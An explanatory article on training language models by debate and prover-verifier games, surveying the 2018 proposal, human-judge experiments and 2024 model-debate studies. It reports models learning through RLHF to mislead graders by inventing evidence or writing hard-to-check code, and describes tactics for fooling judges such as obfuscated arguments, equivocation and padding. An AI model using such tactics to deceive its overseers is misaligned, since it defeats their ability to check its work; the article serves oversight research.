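# Training language models to debate and to prove: from human-judge studies to reinforcement learning

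## Debate and prover–verifier games as ways to train a model

Debate and prover–verifier games are two methods for training language models on tasks that their supervisors cannot reliably grade unaided. The study of how to supervise models on such tasks is called scalable oversight. In a debate, two copies of a model argue against each other, and a judge's verdict decides their rewards. In a prover–verifier game, one model writes solutions and a second, usually smaller model learns to score their correctness. The proposal to train models by debate dates from 2018, when language models were too weak for it. For some years researchers tested the idea with human debaters or with models that had not been trained to debate. By 2026 several groups had run reinforcement learning on whole debates.

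### How a model learns from a grade

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by scoring its answers and making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first teach the model to respond to users' questions. They then collect human comparisons between answers and use them to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer people would prefer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

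That last step usually relies on a policy-gradient method ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each receives a score. In one simple version, the update depends on each answer's advantage, which is its own reward minus the average reward of the other answers in the group. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. PPO and GRPO differ in how they estimate the average, but both limit how much a single update can change the model. If a judge gave every answer 0.9, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the scores.

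The reward can come from a model or a program instead of people. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model acts as the judge, which is cheap and works on any task the judge can read. However, the reward inherits the judge model's blind spots, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, a program replaces the reward model, for example by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running the model's code against tests. RLVR gives the cleanest signal of the three, but it rewards only the final result, not the reasoning behind it. It also needs a key, which the tasks that motivate debate lack.

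The debate literature often uses two techniques that take less compute than reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that a simple classification-style loss on such pairs can replace both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The pairs are often collected before training starts, so the model has less chance to explore new outputs and learn how the judge responds to them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites findings that well-tuned online reinforcement learning can beat DPO where such exploration matters. Best-of-N, which is simpler still, samples N outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it can only select behaviour the model already produces occasionally, and nothing it finds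 on one question carries over to the next.

### When the grader misses errors

All of these methods optimise a stand-in for what the developers want. If the stand-in has systematic errors, the model can raise its reward by exploiting them. Researchers call this reward hacking, or judge hacking when the errors are a judge's. With human graders, the obvious error is approving a wrong answer because it looks right.

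*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect under ordinary training. The study trained two models of about seven billion parameters, one to answer questions about long stories and one to solve programming problems, each with a reward meant to resemble human approval. The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests, because graders in a pilot study had mostly written a couple of simple tests. People then graded outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points while their correctness barely changed, and the graders' false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they accepted, rose by 18.3 points. On the reading questions, where the reward model imitated human ratings of arguments for an answer,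 the false positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The reading model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model had learned to write less readable code that avoided the mistakes people usually look for.

The models were small and the graders were hurried, but nobody had set out to make the models misleading, and the same problem can arise whenever a grader misses some errors. More capable models should make it worse, because the gap between what the model can write and what the grader can check will grow. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, make the same point about model judges, since a previous-generation model will probably grade the next one, and a judge weaker than the policy is the easiest to exploit.

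### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed helping the judge by giving the model an opponent. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses. The agents can share weights, which makes the training a form of self-play, the method behind the strongest programs for Go and chess. As one agent improves, the other faces a harder opponent and must improve too.

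The proposal is to use debate to train a model, which is easy to overlook now that "getting AIs to debate" often means running two chatbots side by side. The debates shape the model's answers during training. Afterward, the model can state its answer without an opponent or a judge.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, and Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge knew none of this beforehand and never hears most of the relevant considerations. The debaters follow one line of argument through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both play well, Alice's failure to find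 a better reply is evidence about the branches that nobody explored.

Debate can let a weak judge check a mathematical claim without doing most of the computation. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a trillion and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, Bob points again, and after about forty rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge needs to do only some simple arithmetic and one primality check.

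Irving and colleagues generalised this into a theorem. If both sides play optimally, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computation can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation runs. A judge who only checks one agent's answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues offered the result as an analogy and did not expect trained networks to reach it. Optimal play is also a strong assumption. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that the original framework lets the honest debater simulate exponentially many steps, which no real system can do.

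In the 2018 paper's only machine experiment, two programs saw a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge, a small image classifier. One program claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was what they could see, which later work calls information asymmetry. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Given six pixels that the debaters chose, it sided with the true claim 88.9% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors debate, because the judge chose between two labels in the debate instead of ten. When any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time. The debaters were untrained search programs that looked ahead through possible moves, so the experiment gives some evidence about strong play against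 a fixed judge but does not test whether training would produce such play.

Irving and colleagues described several ways debate could fail. A judge may keep a false belief whatever the honest agent says. Real agents will play only approximately well, and even if optimal play is honest, near-optimal play may not be. Training might cycle, with both agents becoming honest, forgetting how to expose a lie, and then losing to the next liar. Training a powerful system to be as convincing as possible also sounds much like training it to deceive. On this last worry, they argued that the obvious fix, rewarding both agents for seeming honest, is worse because the agents can collude on a consistent falsehood.

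In the 2018 proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the rules don't force either to lie. Many later experiments instead assign the debaters opposite answers, which simplifies the comparison but rewards one side for defending a false answer. Recent training runs tend to use a proposer that offers a solution and a critic that attacks it. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, for instance, the proposer's reward r is the share of judge votes it wins, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of eight votes accept the solution, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

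### The prover–verifier game

A prover–verifier game also sets models against each other, but much of the training goes into the grader. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues train the models in rounds on school mathematics problems. The verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. The prover then trains by reinforcement learning in two roles. A "helpful" prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convince it. The next round's verifier trains on both kinds. In debate, the judge usually stays frozen and relies on an opponent to point out flaws, whereas here the verifier improves and sees one solution at a time, with no opponent to reply. Kirchner and colleagues also had a different aim, legibility,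 meaning solutions that a person or a weaker model can easily check. The training needs known answers, which hard tasks lack, so the method helps with those tasks only if the habit of writing checkable solutions carries over to them.

### What an opponent adds to the reward

To test whether the opponent in a debate helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed, though the judge may ask questions. In the standard form, the experimenters assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a worst-case imitation of RLHF, in which the feedback does not distinguish correct from incorrect answers. This makes consultancy an easy baseline for debate to beat, because an ordinary model would not argue for the wrong answer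 half the time. In open consultancy, the model picks the answer itself, which is closer to plain RLAIF.

A single model arguing for one side can be a poor guide to the truth. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true and for false claims in conversation with people. Among people with little confidence in their initial view, arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive. Arguments for false claims were relatively less persuasive only among people who were already confident of the truth, and who therefore needed the least help.

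A hypothetical example shows how a critic can strengthen the training signal for true answers. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 whenever the judge accepts its answer. When the model argues alone, the judge accepts true answers with probability 0.80 and false ones with probability 0.70, so a true answer brings 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 more reward on average. Now suppose a critic speaks before the verdict, and the acceptance rates fall to 0.75 for true answers and 0.40 for false ones. The advantage of a true answer rises to 0.35, because the critic lowers the acceptance rate much more for false answers than for true ones. Since policy-gradient training depends on differences in reward, it now pushes the model towards true answers three and a half times as strongly.

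The critic makes the reward far more useful, but it can slightly lower the judge's accuracy, which is the usual measure. If the model is right nine times in ten, the judge gives the correct verdict 75% of the time without the critic (0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30) and 73.5% of the time with it (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.60).

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a judge does more damage by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one, because the first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable and the second only withholds a reward. The sum above weights the two errors equally. A one-point drop in the acceptance of right answers narrows the gap as much as a one-point rise in the acceptance of wrong ones. Their argument seems strongest for hard questions, where every answer the model samples may be wrong. In that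 case, any answer the judge accepts is an error that training makes more likely.

The example also leaves out how the acceptance rates change during training, which is what makes training difficult. Training pushes the proposer toward whatever the judge accepts. If the proposer finds a style of false answer that survives criticism 85% of the time, those answers earn 0.10 more reward than true ones. The critic earns the same reward for getting a true answer rejected as for getting a false one rejected. If it learns attacks that also lower the acceptance rate of true answers to 0.40, true answers lose their advantage. Measurements on untrained models cannot rule out either outcome.

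### Three questions that studies of debate run together

Papers on debate report "accuracy" of two kinds. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is right. Answer accuracy is how often the trained model's own answer is right, whatever the judge says about it. Much of the confusion about whether debate "works" comes from treating one as the other, and it clears up when the claims are set apart as questions:

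1. Does debate help a judge decide?
2. Do better debaters help the judge more?
3. Does training on debate verdicts make the model's own answers better?

Testing whether debate helps a judge decide requires no training. Researchers give the same judge the same questions with a debate, with a consultancy and with no help, and compare the judge's accuracy. A good result would matter even if debate were never used for training, for example to a person deciding whether to trust a model's advice.

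Researchers test whether better debaters help judges more by varying the debaters' skill, with stronger models or best-of-N sampling, and measuring judge accuracy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive and fell as consultants did. This matters for training because rewarding a model based on judges' verdicts trains it to be more persuasive. If more skilled debaters misled judges, the reward would become less reliable as training succeeded. However, the result is about the judge's accuracy and not the model's own answers, since the experimenters assigned each debater its side.

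To find out whether a model's own answers improve, researchers have to optimise the model on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their tests, which involved no training, were a proxy, and that the theory predicts accurate supervision only after the debaters have converged in training. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment used answer accuracy as its main measure and best-of-N as a lower-compute substitute for training. The same year, Kenton and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning and tracked the judge's performance and the model's answers separately.

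Such experiments mostly use mathematics and code, where an answer key exists, and withhold the key from the debate reward so that it can serve as an independent check. A rise in accuracy alone is hard to interpret, because training against a judge without a critic may also improve a model for a while before it starts hacking the judge. Careful researchers therefore also run an RLAIF baseline with no critic and an RLVR run that uses the key, which serves as an approximate ceiling, and measure how much of the gap between them debate closes. If the baseline reaches 70% and the ceiling is 80%, a debate run that reaches 75% has closed half the gap.

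## What the studies with human debaters and judges found, 2020 to 2023

In the first experiments, a person who knew the answer stood in for the model, and a layperson stood in for its supervisor. The experimenters also knew the answer, so they could count how often the layperson found it. In early 2020, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explained the logic in *Writeup* with the example of a physicist paid to answer questions. If a layperson sets the pay by how good the answers look, the physicist has little reason to get them right. Rules that made correct answers pay better for the physicist might also make them earn more reward for a model in training.

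### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

Barnes and colleagues ran their debates at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a firm grasp of the concepts. In one puzzle, the reader must work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one by any means that worked. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

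Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on each. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the debate away from the weak parts of their case. So the researchers made the debaters choose one disputed claim at the end of each round and argue only about it in the next, much as the debaters in the prime-counting example narrow their dispute to a single number.

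Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, it does displace more water, but the overflow doesn't follow. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't change. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which step was under attack, and the honest debater had only 250 characters to explain the trick. To counter this, the researchers used cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who can't know which meaning will later be convenient. Models can be copied this way, but the human debaters had to approximate it, for example by going back and replaying a round.

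### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the next problem, which they had not been able to solve, in *Debate update*. They wrote that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, though neither can say where. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration involves factoring, and a slightly simplified version runs as follows. Two debaters disagree about whether a number N, some 600 digits long, is prime. In fact it is the product of two large primes. The honest debater knows that N is not prime, because standard tests can establish this without finding the factors. The dishonest debater says that N is prime. If that were false, N would have a factor somewhere between 2 and the square root of N, so the dishonest debater cuts this range at a point that makes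 both parts equally likely to contain a factor, and makes two claims:

1. N has no factor in the lower part.
2. N has no factor in the upper part.

Exactly one claim is false. In the prime-counting example, the honest debater could count the primes in each half and point to the wrong total. Here, the honest debater would have to factor N to know which claim to attack, and neither debater can do that. The honest debater has to guess, and the opponent splits the chosen part again. After ten rounds, the chance that the honest debater is still attacking a false claim is 1 in 1,024, and the remaining range is far too long to check.

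The same trick works in pure logic for any false conclusion F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that both sides think is 50% likely, then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these is false: the first if A is false, the second if A is true. The debater can defend each claim in the same way. To support A, the debater picks another statement B that both sides think is 50% likely and asserts "if B, then A" and "if that implication holds, then A". Splitting "if A, then F" the same way gives four steps in total, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten levels of splitting give 1,024 steps with still only one error.

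A judge who accepts whatever the opponent can't refute will accept obfuscated arguments, but one who learns to reject long arguments on principle will also reject many sound ones. Barnes and Christiano did not think the factoring example would fool anyone for long, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find. They were more worried about the physics puzzles they had been studying. For every puzzle, they thought it possible to build an obfuscated argument from claims that an honest debater might plausibly make. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. One they wrote out had reached about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded, and the debaters' largest disagreement over any end point was roughly 100% against 96%. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

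This undermines the most attractive part of the 2018 theory, that a judge can treat an opponent's failure to refute an argument as evidence for it. The failure is evidence only if the opponent could have found any flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with debaters of realistic computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. These are roughly the claims whose whole proof is short enough to write down and check, with some help from random sampling. A judge could do about as well by reading a single written proof, so debate keeps little of its theoretical advantage.

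It is much less clear how often the problem would arise in practice. The researchers published worked examples but no success rates. A few people who knew the puzzles well had built the examples, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Still, a debater trained to win needs only one strategy that works, and this strategy is simple enough to learn. Later researchers designed new debate rules specifically to counter it.

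### Reading comprehension with one turn, then two

A group at New York University tried an easier kind of question. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) had introduced a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), many of them science fiction stories. People who had read a passage wrote and checked its questions. Human accuracy was 93.5%, but people working under tight time limits could answer only half the questions. The set was useful for debate because a debater could know a story thoroughly while the judge had no time to read it.

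Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, took questions about stories and paired each correct answer with a tempting wrong one. Fourteen freelance writers argued for one answer or the other in at most 500 characters, backed by one to three short excerpts from the story. Writers earned a 10-cent bonus each time a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents for a wrong one, since wrong answers are harder to defend. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds with each story. Some saw only the story, some also saw both sides' excerpts, and some saw the arguments as well.

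The excerpts made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. About half the questions had a wrong answer that both hurried and careful readers found tempting. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts added and 71.7% with the arguments too. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted and ignored the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format was too limited to count as debate, because the writers worked independently and did not respond to each other's points.

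A follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments by professional writers to the existing arguments. The 16 judges, the better half of a pilot group of 32, had up to five minutes for each judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and excerpts, 72.8% with the arguments added, and 72.2% with the counter-arguments added as well. Some of the remaining judgments were abstentions, but errors also rose slightly, from about 17% to about 21%. When the researchers raised the reward for abstaining, the error rate was close to 13.5% with or without arguments. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

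The arguments may have added little because the judges already reached about 75% accuracy from five minutes with the story and a few well-chosen excerpts. With only 16 judges, the study could also have missed a small benefit. Poor writing does not seem to explain the result, since raters gave each kind of argument an average above 7 out of 10 and found that at least 85% of the counter-arguments engaged with the point they were meant to answer.

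### Hiding the story from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judge read any of the story, so the judge knew it only through the debaters, who had read it. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. Between February and August 2023, they completed 413 sessions on especially hard QuALITY questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

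The judge began each session by stating how likely each answer seemed. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns with the judge, who could ask questions or demand evidence. Each speech could run to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so a debater could lie about what a passage meant but couldn't invent a quotation. After every round, the judge gave new probabilities and decided whether to continue.

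The scoring rewarded honest probabilities and discouraged long sessions. If p is the final probability the judge assigned to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue, the judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t. A judge who continued twice and ended 90% sure scored −0.25 if that answer was right and −3.42 if it was wrong. A judge who stopped at the start with 50% on each answer scored −1.

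To compare with debate, the researchers invented consultancy, here with a human expert as the consultant. Barnes and colleagues had earlier planned to compare debate with a single explanation of a right or wrong answer, but dropped the comparison. In consultancy, the judge can instead question the expert for as long as seems worthwhile. Michael and colleagues also doubled the consultant's limits on text and quotation, so that a round of consultancy could contain as much material as a round of debate. They ran both conditions again with GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, in place of the human experts, but kept human judges.

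| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters) | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04), and the sessions were about a third shorter. Because some of the questions were faulty or arguable, the researchers estimated that even a perfect process would reach only about 92.5% accuracy. The results were worse by score than by accuracy, because the scoring heavily penalized overconfident mistakes and extra rounds. Human debate was the only condition in which the average judge scored higher than they would have by answering "50–50"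 immediately.

The ten-point gap is real evidence, though not overwhelming. The researchers added consultancy only partway through the project, so the mix of participants differed between conditions. When they adjusted for who was judging, the gap remained statistically significant, but barely (p = 0.0487).

The judges' mistakes help explain why having an opponent mattered. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. If the judge asked for passages that supported the other answer, the consultant could say there weren't any, whereas an opponent in a debate would quote them. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in a third the judge had stopped after one round or immediately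 after changing their mind.

### Why GPT-4 showed no benefit

When GPT-4 argued in place of people, debate did no better than consultancy. The model quoted far less of the story than people did and often repeated itself. In debates, 35% of its quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges also rated it much worse than people at engaging with its opponent's points.

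GPT-4 also lacked the skill at deception that consultancy calls for. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest might be one reason.

They also drew a more hopeful conclusion from the comparison. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%, the pattern supporters of debate would want to see as experts improve. However, neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from either human one. People and GPT-4 also differ in much besides skill, so two results for each method are weak evidence of a trend.

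### Why debate helped this time

Michael and colleagues attributed their success, after earlier QuALITY studies had failed, to three changes. First, their debates had no fixed end, so a debater considering a false claim had to expect a reply. Second, the judge could ask for clarification. Third, the judge depended entirely on the debaters, whereas judges in the earlier studies could skim the story and may have paid little attention to the arguments.

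These explanations are plausible, but nobody tested the changes one at a time. The comparisons also differed, since Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help someone who already has the story and some excerpts, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two experts are better than one for someone who has neither. Michael and colleagues had no condition in which the judge saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, although a similar condition worked best in the one-turn study. The amount of quotation can't explain their result, because consultants quoted more per round than debaters did. But some of the benefit may have come from having quotations chosen by both sides, and the study can't separate that from the effect of the arguments.

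Obfuscated arguments caused no serious trouble in these debates, but we can infer little from that about the physics problem. An opponent can often settle an argument about a story by quoting a passage, and the human debaters revealed only 3.5% of a story on average. A chain of physical reasoning has no such text to search. Michael and colleagues left open whether the problem would return on harder questions.

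### Nobody was learning to beat the judge

The debaters in these studies wanted to win. Writers earned bonuses, the New York debaters competed on leaderboards, and participants met to discuss sessions that had gone wrong. But these pressures were very weak compared with reinforcement learning over many thousands of debates.

The judges had weaknesses that a model could learn to exploit through such training. In the one-turn study, each additional ten words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, and each additional excerpt added 4.2 points, even though arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long. A model trained against those judges could therefore gain by padding its arguments. In the 2023 debates, 29% of the mistaken verdicts involved a dishonest debater appealing to the judge's false intuition, and judges who were at least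 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023), one of the researchers, found it worrying that judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions after months of intensive work.

An audience member at that talk asked whether the best strategy in debate might be to hide mistakes where people fail to look. Bowman replied that using a small group of heavily trained judges would reduce the danger, and guessed that a careful person eventually stops falling for a fallacy after opponents have pointed it out often enough. If some weaknesses survive even that, he said, "then none of this works". The human studies can't settle this question. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their judges may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters never discovered the strategies that would have fooled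 the judges.

The studies also measured how accurate the judges were, not how accurate the answers were. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, still described training more accurate models as a goal that debate research had not yet reached.

Michael and colleagues proposed training a model to judge as people do, then training debaters against it through self-play, while people kept correcting the judge as the debaters improved. They warned against using only debaters that earlier training had made helpful and honest. Such models might never try the most effective lies, and honest debaters would then get no practice refuting those lies before more capable models discovered them.

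## Stronger debaters and weaker judges, tested without training, 2024

Two studies in 2024 compared a wider range of debaters than Michael and colleagues had, and all the debaters were models. The first, by Khan and colleagues, won a best paper award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The second, by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested many more kinds of question. The researchers varied the debaters' strength by using different models and by choosing the best of several arguments. Neither group's main experiments changed any debater's weights, although Quanta Magazine later reported that models in the first study "had been trained specifically to be persuasive".

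### How to make a debater stronger without training it

Khan and colleagues used QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. They kept only questions that every unhurried reader, but fewer than half of the hurried readers, had answered correctly. Over three rounds, one copy of a model defended the right answer and another defended the most tempting wrong one, each writing at most 150 words per round. Both copies wrote at the same time, so neither could respond to the other's latest points until the next round. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations. Consultants could write 300 words per round, so consultancies and debates had the same total length.

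The researchers strengthened debaters mainly through best-of-N sampling, in which they generated up to 32 candidate arguments and used the one with the highest score. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the main judge, scored each candidate without seeing the story. It read the candidate beside a dummy reply in which the opponent only insisted on being right, and the score was the probability it then gave to the debater's answer. In one published example, two candidates scored 99.98% and 95.4%, so either would have won.

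The researchers also tried critique and refinement, in which another model that had read the story wrote up to 16 critiques of an argument, a rater picked the most helpful one, and the debater revised the argument. This made debaters more persuasive, but less so than best-of-N did with the same number of calls to the debater model.

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a debater's answer. Because some answers are easier to defend, each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping sides. Twenty debaters built from four models played a tournament, and the researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)). The researchers gave Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, a rating of zero when it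 argued without selection. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 averaged 141 across the model judges, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 69% against Claude 2.1 without selection. Both measures can be calculated without an answer key, so developers could also use them on questions whose answers nobody knows.

### Accuracy rose with debaters' skill and fell with consultants'

Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, picked the right answer more often when the debater had a higher rating. Separate ratings for the two sides may explain this, since models were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. With consultants, best-of-N helped the wrong side more, and judge accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suspected that ordinary training had already made the models good at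 defending correct answers, leaving more room for improvement at defending false ones.

The most optimised experts, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, gave these results:

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

Debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a model judge that saw only the question and one that read the story. In the human experiments, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make them more accurate in debate. Comparisons with the 60% human baseline are looser, because those judges answered a different set of 24 questions.

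There is much less evidence that people also benefit from more skilled debaters. When Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters, human judges were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, where debate accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. But the judges' accuracy was nearly the same with both weaker debaters, although the debaters' Elo ratings were 139 points apart. People and model judges evidently don't find quite the same things persuasive.

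### Most of the help came from quotations

Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations. The judge was more accurate than in normal debates when shown only the quotations, and less accurate when shown only the arguments. Parrish and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with people. Of the human judges Khan and colleagues surveyed, 81% said they relied mainly on quotations. The honest debater had chosen its quotations badly in 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict.

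Extra rounds did not help either. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker judges became less accurate as the debate went on. These debates seem to have worked more because both sides looked for evidence than because each side exposed the other's errors, as the 2018 proposal intended. Looking for evidence is useful, but it is much easier than exposing errors.

The models' earlier training may also have helped the debaters arguing for the truth. Models assigned a wrong answer sometimes conceded, which revealed the right answer to the judge. Khan and colleagues put much effort into writing prompts that prevented this. They chose prompts by Elo rating instead of judge accuracy, because a prompt that makes dishonest debaters concede raises accuracy but makes them worse at debating. Training a model only to win would discourage it from conceding, so it could shrink the advantage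 of arguing for the truth.

At first the judge gave fake quotations as much weight as real ones, so the researchers had to rewrite its prompt. It also favored longer arguments, and its verdict could change when the two answers swapped places. Word limits and judging each debate in both orders reduced these problems.

### A judge that agreed too readily

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) objected to the comparison with consultancy because the GPT-4-Turbo judge had agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, whichever answer they defended.

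A judge that agrees with its consultant 90% of the time can be right in at most 60% of sessions, because consultants defended the right answer in only half of them. Even if the judge accepts every right answer, it must also accept 80% of the wrong ones, which gives an accuracy of (100% + 20%)/2. Debate has no such limit, because agreeing with one debater means rejecting the other. Some of the 22-point gap between debate and consultancy for model judges therefore reflects a habit of agreeing, which developers might correct without adding an opponent. When Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned a judge to remove the habit, consultancy accuracy showed no clear trend as consultants became more persuasive.

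The objection weakens the claim that persuasive consultants necessarily make judges worse, but it leaves much of the case for debate intact. Human judges were 78% accurate in consultancy, so they cannot have been agreeing with the consultant that often, and they were still ten percentage points more accurate with debate.

### Nine tasks instead of one

Kenton and colleagues ran debates on nine sets of questions, using 128 two-answer questions from each. In three sets, only the debaters could read a source text. These were a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, a version of the graduate-level science test GPQA that came with an expert's explanation, and QuALITY. In five others, the judge and debaters had the same information. These covered school mathematics (with short programs as the answers), formal logic, common misconceptions, general academic knowledge, and GPQA without the explanations.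 The ninth set combined text and images, which everyone could see.

Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants, and four models served as judges. The researchers compared debate with consultancy and with a simpler baseline in which the judge answered the question without help. On tasks without hidden text, this baseline is harder for debate to beat than consultancy, because a consultant may leave the judge worse off than no advice would.

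Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. Compared with direct answering without the hidden text, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Debate with a hidden text | Debate without a hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | better | worse |

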